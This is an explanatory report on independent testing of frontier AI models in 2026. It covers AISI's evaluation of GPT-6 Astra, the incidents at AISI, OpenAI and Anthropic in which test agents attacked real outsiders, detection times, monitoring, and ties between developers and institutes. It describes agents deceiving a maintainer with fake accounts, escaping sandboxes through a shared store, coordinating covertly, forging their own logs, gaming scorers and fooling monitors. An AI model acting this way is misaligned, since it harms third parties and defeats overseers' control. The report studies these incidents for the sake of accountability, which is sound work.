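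In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after writing in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Souly and colleagues could not have learned from Astra's actions alone that it had recognised the reply as automatic. They could see this because OpenAI had given them full access to Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

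They then added one line to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, which made the remaining attacks harder to find. Five runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack at the original rate, but it takes 36 runs at the lower rate. As a developer improves its model's behaviour, an institute therefore has to spend more to find the problems that remain.

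The main doubt about the results is whether Astra recognised that it was in a simulation. Souly and colleagues think that some of the attacks may have happened because it did. Their percentages are therefore better evidence of a difference between models than of how often Astra would attack in the real world. Even that difference is uncertain, because a model that is better at spotting a simulation may behave differently for that reason alone.

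OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* is more reassuring. It reports that, in the company's own evaluations, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be true, since OpenAI's covers restrictions in general and AISI's covers one kind of situation with the filters off. But a reader of OpenAI's summary alone would have expected Astra to attack outsiders less often than Sol, and AISI found that it did so more than four times as often. This is a good argument for paying evaluators outside the company to test its models.

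AISI knew what behaviour to look for because it had already seen a model do it. Help Net Security quotes the institute's warning that finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question". The formula does not solve this problem, because it gives the number of runs needed to see a behaviour that the evaluator would recognise.

### What money cannot buy

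A larger budget lets an institute start more runs at once, but it doesn't make any run finish sooner. If a developer allows one week for testing and each run takes 42.6 hours, as GPT-6 Astra's median run did on Zero Energy, evaluators can fit in three consecutive rounds. They might discover a mistake in the prompt after the first round and a behaviour that deserves its own test after the second. By the time they have run that test, the week is almost over. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers demand very fast results, which leaves outside evaluators unable to give a confident assessment.

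*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) lists three things that a developer controls, which are how much time evaluators have, how deeply they can examine the model, and how much the company tells them about it. The paper proposes three access levels. At the lowest, AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access, so they can send the model prompts and read its answers but learn very little else. At the highest, AL3, they can examine the model's inner workings and receive comprehensive information. The European Union's code of practice for developers asks for "appropriate" access without saying which level it means. AISI had clearly better than black-box access to Astra, with the filters off and the reasoning visible, because OpenAI agreed to it.

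Evaluators may also test the wrong version. Before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute tested one version of the model and later received a newer one, which did better at hacking. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version finished a cyber range called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six. That difference alone could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also solved a second range, a simulated industrial control system, that no model had solved before.

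Changes before release can also make a model safer. OpenAI said that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. By the time AISI published its findings, the public version had been on sale for two weeks. Whether a change makes a model safer or less safe, an institute needs to know about it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to expire automatically when the facts behind it change.

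Developers' own logs may be more valuable than extra tests. Anthropic searched 141,000 evaluation transcripts it already had and at first found three break-ins. If each was a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, an institute that ran 2,995 tests of its own would have had only a 6% chance of seeing at least one break-in. For a 95% chance, it would have needed about 141,000 runs. At $168 each, those would cost almost $24 million, nearly a third of AISI's annual budget.

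Logs would also show how a company uses its models internally, which an outside test can't reproduce without knowing what the company's agents are allowed to do. An agent that looks harmless in a sealed test may have passwords to important systems in its daily work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the internal use of models, including those a company never releases, as well as training methods, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They describe four levels of assurance and think no one achieves more than the lowest today. They say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now no budget would let an institute prove that a developer had shown it everything.

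## How fast were the incidents of 2026 detected and halted?

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 began during tests. At AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, agents that were supposed to hack practice targets attacked real people and companies instead, and each organisation had to notice and stop the attacks.

Two intervals measure how fast each incident was detected and halted. The detection delay runs from the first harmful action until someone responsible for the agents recognises it, and the containment time runs from then until the harmful activity ends. A warning that nobody understands does not end the detection delay, so the table lists the first signal separately.

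| Incident (2026) | First harmful action | First signal | Recognition | Containment | Public disclosure | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | 25 July | A student's warning on GitHub | 28 July | Within an hour of AISI's alert | 4 August | The student |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal software store | 26 June | Security alert on 27 June | 5 July | 5 July | By 26 August | OpenAI's security monitoring |
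| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | Forbidden internet access, seen around 26 May | 20 July | Attack over by 13 July, before OpenAI recognised it | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | 9 July | Security alert on 19 July | 19 July | First runs stopped five and a half hours after the alert | 5 August | OpenAI's security monitoring |
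| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | Before late July | None known | Late July | Runs already over | 30 July | Anthropic, searching old records |
| A fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | None known | August | Run already over | After 31 August | Anthropic, searching old records |

These dates depend on what counts as harm. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents wrote to an outside platform for the first time, using Hugging Face users' login tokens that they had found exposed online. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it has no evidence linking this to the July attack. OpenAI's detection delay was nine days if counted from the attack on 11 July, or 55 days if counted from 26 May.

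### AISI took three days to notice and an hour to stop

AISI deliberately connected its July test to the internet, because a real attacker would have internet access, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents therefore did not have to escape from anything. One of them, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that infecting an open-source project on GitHub would give it control of its practice target, so it proposed a change that would add malicious code to the project.

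Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the code and warned the project's maintainer, SC Media (2026) reports. The agent altered the code, argued with him, and used a second false account to vouch for the first. Demir did not realise he was arguing with software and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the change. GitHub also suspended one of the agent's accounts, and the agent appealed. Neither Demir nor GitHub could have alerted AISI at that point, because nothing about the accounts showed whose agent was behind them.

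AISI's own general security monitoring detected the activity on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, three days after it began, when data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, so AISI caught it partly because those restrictions had led it to do something conspicuous. An agent that carried out its deception entirely over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

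The team running the test began reading the agent's record within minutes of the alert and found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and suspended access to Mythos 5 and three other models across the organisation. Within an hour of the alert, every run had ended and staff had isolated the machines.

Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report in which the worst run, by a single agent, lasts 34.5 hours. The whole incident lasted from 25 to 28 July. By either measure, AISI took far longer to detect the problem than to stop it.

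AISI did not monitor the agents as they worked. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network restrictions, and thought their attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" in that setting. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, which makes the omission harder to excuse but also means that AISI knew how to fix it.

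AISI also acknowledges that it was lucky. It says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. If Demir had trusted his doubts, an hour's containment on Tuesday might have come too late for anyone who had installed the code.

### What AISI changed

Since the incident, AISI has required a justification for giving agents internet access in a test. It is building network controls into its cyber ranges and adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also introducing a language model that monitors an agent's actions as they happen and can flag or block them. By November, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI was deploying monitoring during its evaluations and still extending it.

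SC Media reports that AISI also thought clearer instructions might help, such as telling agents not to deceive real people. Unlike a monitor that can block actions, instructions depend on the agent's cooperation, and AISI's own follow-up experiments suggest they are a weak safeguard. Its researchers simulated the incident up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway in every sample they observed. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

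The institute is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, a total of about 40,000 transcripts according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). In August AISI was still settling the scope of an outside review by METR, the non-profit evaluator, and by November it was giving METR the transcripts and access it needed. The review matters because AISI has so far been the main source on its own failure, a situation it finds unsatisfactory when the failure is a developer's.

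### OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack

OpenAI ran its agents in separate, sealed environments, but let them fetch software packages from a shared internal store. In May, some agents in training had tasks that they could not finish without files from outside. They began leaving notes in the store for other agents, and by 26 May they had found a way to reach the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access, but nobody stopped the training runs.

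A month later, on 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. The people on call traced it to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board and a route through the network. But they advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. This one seems to have been a failure to act, because the responders had most of the important facts two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

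The agents stayed in the store for another week, until their heavy activity crashed it late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The responders took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. According to its report, agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

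The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. In under 13 hours, agents went from running code in one small part of the company's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded private code. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data.

A different intrusion finally prompted OpenAI to stop its agents. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and took control of an underlying machine.

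On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had left on an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. The match showed that OpenAI and Hugging Face might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the discovery partly because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it.

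Shutting down the model most responsible took longer. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had closed all work involving that family of research models. It stopped the model's training and use on 25 July, and found one more version still running on 29 July.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, devoted its first thematic brief to the case on 21 September. According to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel noted that engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, and that the agents had rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. The timeline is even less reassuring, because the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before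 the alarm went off, so OpenAI did not stop it.

### How OpenAI plans to respond faster

OpenAI already had a system that monitored the chain of thought of models in normal use, but it did not cover the evaluation. OpenAI says that if it had, the security team would have been alerted more than a day before the breach. This is the company's judgement of its own tool in hindsight, but a day's warning would have been valuable, given how far the agents got in 13 hours.

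The company now wants automated monitors to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and to pause the activity if no employee can respond quickly. Thirty minutes would be a great improvement on nine days. But on 27 June, responders investigated and decided to let the evaluation continue, so slow notification was not the problem in that case.

The plan also addresses that decision more directly. OpenAI is writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, such as agents getting round security controls or coordinating across separate runs, and clarifying who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate a system or restart it. If such rules had existed in June, staff would have had to decide whether to stop because of the message board alone, and the decision would not have depended on how alarming the board looked to whoever was on call that Saturday.

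### What METR and Redwood could examine

On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their own report on the attack. It doesn't explain OpenAI's delay, because OpenAI did not ask them to study it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to study only events from 7 to 13 July. The investigators give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems and OpenAI's own investigation. So OpenAI is the only source for why its staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

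The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

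These findings help explain why the attack was hard to follow. The agents sent 70,000 messages between the afternoon of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about nine a minute, day and night, which is more than any human team could have kept up with. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked contained at least one successful small forgery. Someone who relied only on those records would have thought the agents behaved slightly better than they did. But the agents were not supposed to communicate at all, so a single message should have been enough to show that something was wrong.

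Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not say why those runs ended. If they ended because they reached a preset limit, that limit did more to contain the attack than any decision OpenAI made that weekend.

The terms of access limit how far readers can rely on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted otherwise. There was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to analyse the transcripts. They also admitted that, in some editing decisions, they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on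 the LessWrong version blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also thinks a full inquiry should establish whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could publish basic facts sooner.

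Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses this. It lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

### Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records

An outside partner built hacking exercises for Anthropic in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody at Anthropic or the partner realised at the time that the targets were real.

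Some incidents caused considerable harm. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database with credentials leaked by one of those systems. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from various points.

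Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it published on 30 July. The search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and it missed a set of transcripts. Collecting records to give to METR for its investigation helped Anthropic find that set in August, and the set contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, 2026). In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after trying and failing to abandon its task, so Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in.

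Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but an AI model was judging the records of other AI models, and it could find only incidents in the transcripts that the first scan had picked out.

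The company also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its new monitors, which can block an action while an agent is working, caught them reliably. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. An organisation could therefore spend a lot of money on this second kind of monitoring and still miss its most serious incident.

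### Do money and staff explain the difference?

Greater resources did not guarantee faster detection. AISI has the fewest resources of the three, with about 100 technical staff and £60 million for the year, yet it noticed within three days what its agents were doing to outsiders. OpenAI took nine days on the most favourable count, and Anthropic took months in at least one case. Hugging Face, which is far smaller than OpenAI, noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

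The best defence of the resource explanation is that resources should be measured relative to the number of agents, and AISI, though small, had plenty by that measure. It had 122 runs to check, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. AISI had almost one technical employee for every run, even if most of them were busy with other work. OpenAI would have needed tens of thousands of reviewers to match that ratio.

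Staff who monitored tests at weekends might have caught two of the incidents sooner. AISI's agents began to misbehave on a Saturday, and AISI noticed on the Tuesday morning. The attack on Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. But OpenAI had people on call at weekends, and they responded to alerts on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. On 27 June they found the right evaluation but left it running. A larger team with the same rules would probably not have done better.

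Purpose-built monitoring better explains how fast the incidents were detected. OpenAI had a system that it thinks would have raised the alarm, but had not applied it to this evaluation. UK AISI had the expertise, having published the first lessons from its attempts to defeat AI companies' internal monitors on 23 July, two days before agents in its own unmonitored test began to attack real people. Monitoring costs money, but both organisations had the means to start. Both had assumed that an agent's attacks during a hacking test were harmless because they were expected.

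Such a monitor is also harder to design than an ordinary safety filter. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the company's three main incidents. But evaluators switch those filters off because the filters would block the hacking they want to measure. The monitor has to let an agent attack a practice target but stop the same attack on someone else's machine, so it needs an exact list of the test machines in advance.

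Clear responsibility for the test probably helped AISI as well. Its security team raised the alarm, the team that had designed the test read the records, and the organisation stopped everything within the hour. OpenAI had to combine what different teams knew about security, training and model behaviour, and its leaders didn't learn about the message board when the on-call staff did. An outside company had built Anthropic's exercises, and Anthropic relied on the company's claim that they were sealed. Anthropic has since set requirements for such partners to meet before they run unreleased models without filters.

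All three organisations were free to stop their own tests, so this freedom cannot explain why one was faster, though it was still necessary. AISI could end 122 runs in an hour because they were running on its own systems and nobody else had to agree. That speed is therefore very weak evidence of how quickly AISI could halt an incident inside a company. If AISI had learned on 27 June what OpenAI's responders knew, it could have urged OpenAI to stop the evaluation but could not have switched anything off.

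Money matters most for searching old records, because the cost rises with the number of runs. If a model could review each transcript for ten cents, reviewing Anthropic's 9.2 million would cost $920,000, and reviewing AISI's 40,000 would cost $4,000. The real price is probably higher, since many transcripts are very long. AISI could afford to search its own records even at $10 per transcript, but it could not afford to search every developer's records, even if they all handed them over.

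### Why so few cases cannot settle it

Three organisations are too few for this kind of comparison. They differed in budget, number of agents, monitoring, internal organisation and type of test, and any one of these differences could explain their order. Chance also played a large part. The table might look very different if AISI's agent had avoided Tor or if Hugging Face had not disclosed its breach.

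The record also includes only incidents that someone found and then published. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls the July attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish without human direction. Anthropic's model had broken into outside systems in January, but that break-in took about seven months to find, so an average of Anthropic's detection delays calculated at the end of July would have left it out. Published figures therefore make detection look faster than it is, because the incidents that take longest to find are counted last and those that nobody finds are never counted.

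This bias may be greater for organisations that search their records thoroughly, because they will find more old incidents and report longer delays than those that never look. Anthropic's seven-month delay may partly reflect a more thorough search. According to Constantin (2026), *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*, the AISI case and two further OpenAI cases, all published on 4 August, brought the number of such disclosures to at least four in a month. This cluster could mean that agents had suddenly become more dangerous, or that OpenAI's announcement on 21 July had prompted others to start looking.

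Each organisation also chose when to start timing. AISI measured its one hour from the alert, which leaves out the three days before it. OpenAI's summary dates its detection of suspicious activity to 19 July, although the report's own table of events includes the alert of 5 July and its body describes the alert of 27 June. A careful reader can see these choices, but the headline figures of "one hour" and "nine days" are not comparable, because the first is AISI's containment time and the second is OpenAI's detection delay.

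Drills would produce better evidence than waiting for more accidents. An outside evaluator could plant an agent that misbehaves on a signal, in a test where it can do no real harm, and time how long the staff take to notice and stop it. Repeating the drill with more agents, at a weekend, or with the monitor switched off would show how much each of these matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar. They say a company should show that someone has used its power to stop or tested it under independent observation, or else admit that neither has happened. A drill would also have shown OpenAI, without harming Hugging Face, how its on-call staff would respond to an alert like the one on 27 June.

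## What do institutes receive from the developers they test?

Taxpayers pay for AISI and CAISI, but without the developers' cooperation the two institutes could test only what any customer can buy. Developers give them access to unreleased models and switch off safeguards for the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also contribute to a research fund that AISI runs, and several of AISI's senior staff used to work for companies that it now tests. A developer could withdraw its money or its models at any time, and although AISI could easily do its testing without the money, it needs the models.

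### Cash for research grants

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The fund started with just over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences and two British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. The announcement gives no separate figure for Anthropic or Microsoft.

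AISI runs the selection for Alignment Project grants, which are worth up to £1 million each. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a "moderation board" examined the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, with an average grant of about £450,000.

Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects won, and AISI's description of the process includes no role for funders. But the announcement does not name the reviewers. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, is listed as a member of AISI's advisory board. The announcement does not suggest that he took part in the decision. Outsiders can't check how the reviewers handled such connections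 unless AISI publishes the reviewers' names and says who recused themselves from which decisions.

If OpenAI left the fund, AISI could award about 12 fewer grants in a round of the same size. Testing would continue and testers would keep their salaries, so OpenAI could put very little pressure on AISI by threatening to leave. The money may matter more to ministers. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced OpenAI's contribution at an international summit in India, according to the UK government.

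### Who may spend the £200 million in credits?

AISI does not appear to receive any of the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic pledged in October 2026. HM Treasury assigns them to the new AI Biosecurity Lab and lists AISI's extra £120 million separately. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* describes the recipient more broadly as the biosecurity initiative, which also includes £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London start-up, promised help other than credits.

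The lab will depend on developers far more than AISI does. The government is giving the lab £100 million. If the companies supplied the full £200 million in credits and later withdrew them, the lab would lose two thirds of its announced resources. But its job is to detect biological threats, not to judge OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

AISI could still feel some pressure through its ministers. If its biologists found that a new OpenAI model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, they would be reporting that to a government that wanted OpenAI to keep supplying the lab.

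The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2026, an MP asked whether these contained specific, measurable deliverables. Narayan replied that the government had signed them to support cooperation with industry, and referred to the published texts (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI itself signed a research agreement in December 2025 with Google DeepMind, a company it also tests.

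### How AISI lost access in September 2026

AISI's early access to models is voluntary and can end quickly. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

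On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, explains that the companies had to choose between refusing AISI and annoying the White House. When it launched Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to give more partners, including foreign ones, access as soon as possible.

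Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the news on 11 October that Washington had relented. It lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. American developers can now share models early without defying the administration, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, but they are not required to.

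An older agreement between the British and American governments had not protected AISI. In April 2024 the two countries' institutes agreed to share access to models, and later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to the AI Security Institute. CAISI's testing agreements with developers have become harder to examine. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of those with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

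Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI four weeks after AISI published its report on Mythos 5's attacks on real people. Anthropic also excluded every other foreign organisation, and British officials blamed a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, so AISI would probably have lost access even if its report had been gentler. But a developer does not have to explain why it withholds a model, so a decision to punish an institute for its findings could look much the same from outside.

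### What OpenAI switched off for the testers

Early access is much more useful to testers when the developer also removes the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, internal policy guidance, and "helpful-only" versions of its models, with some guardrails removed. It also let the testers read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger, so they could see why a monitor had missed something.

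OpenAI also turned off its system for banning suspicious accounts. With the system on, the testers would have had to spend time avoiding bans, as a real attacker would. The testers could disable one protection at a time to find out how well the others worked without it.

The two teams met about once a week. AISI found a way past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, including settings that let dangerous material in or out without triggering any moderation. It also found several universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on almost any forbidden question. By the end, finding another one took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

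CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 shows why testers' skill matters as much as their access. CAISI found two security flaws that seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a technique that hijacks an AI agent by feeding it malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

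Developers have continued to publish faults that AISI finds. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several faults found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since each company chooses what to include. OpenAI's account of 2025 is good evidence that the tests found real faults, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that OpenAI disclosed all of them.

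Such close work also makes it harder for AISI to judge the result. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger, but AISI had spent months helping to strengthen them. An accountant who audits accounts they helped prepare has the same difficulty. AISI could reduce the problem by having people who had not taken part in the weekly meetings run the final test.

A developer could weaken AISI's testing without attracting the attention that shutting AISI out would. It could supply the model with the filters on, or hide the chain of thought, and still truthfully announce that AISI had tested its product. AISI needed to see the chain of thought, for example, to find that GPT-6 Astra had recognised an automatic reply. If AISI always published what access it had received, readers could at least notice when a developer began to offer less.

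### Staff who used to work for developers

Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI also has technical staff who came from Anthropic, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint. CAISI has recruited from OpenAI and Anthropic too.

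A developer can withdraw a model from an institute, but it cannot take back what its former employees on the institute's staff know about how it works. The developer could still influence a former employee who owns its shares or hopes to return for much higher pay.

Shares are the easier problem, because an institute can require its staff to sell them, as AISI's chair sold his stake in Anthropic. Keeping staff away from tests of companies they hold shares in would not be enough, because someone with shares in OpenAI might gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. There are so few leading developers that this person would have to stay out of most of AISI's important work.

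The hope of a future job is harder to regulate, since testers may not know where they will work next. This hope does not always make them lenient, because a developer that wants to hire good hackers may be impressed by someone who broke through its safeguards in six hours. Managers probably have more reason to be lenient, because a developer may value them mainly for their good relations with government.

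In September 2026, Anthropic hired Matt Clifford, the prime minister's AI adviser until 2025, to lead its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which, like Anthropic, contributes to the Alignment Project. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from any ARIA business that concerned the company, under an arrangement with the business department.

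Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic "a clear conflict of interest" with his role as chair of ARIA, in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned as chair within days. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he agreed, at the government's request, to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a successor.

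Onwurah also asked the government whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve. Recusal works when a conflict affects a few decisions, but much of ARIA's research involves AI. A chair who also worked for an AI company could avoid every vote about that company and still see a rival's plans in a grant application. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), committee chair Liam Byrne asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict and asked whether it would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies.

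Britain's main rules for people who leave government are the Business Appointment Rules. Liam Booth-Smith, a former chief of staff at 10 Downing Street, sought advice under them in 2025 before joining Anthropic's external affairs team. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) says the committee considered his decisions in office and the information and influence he might offer Anthropic. AISI's staff work for a ministry, so the rules presumably cover them too.

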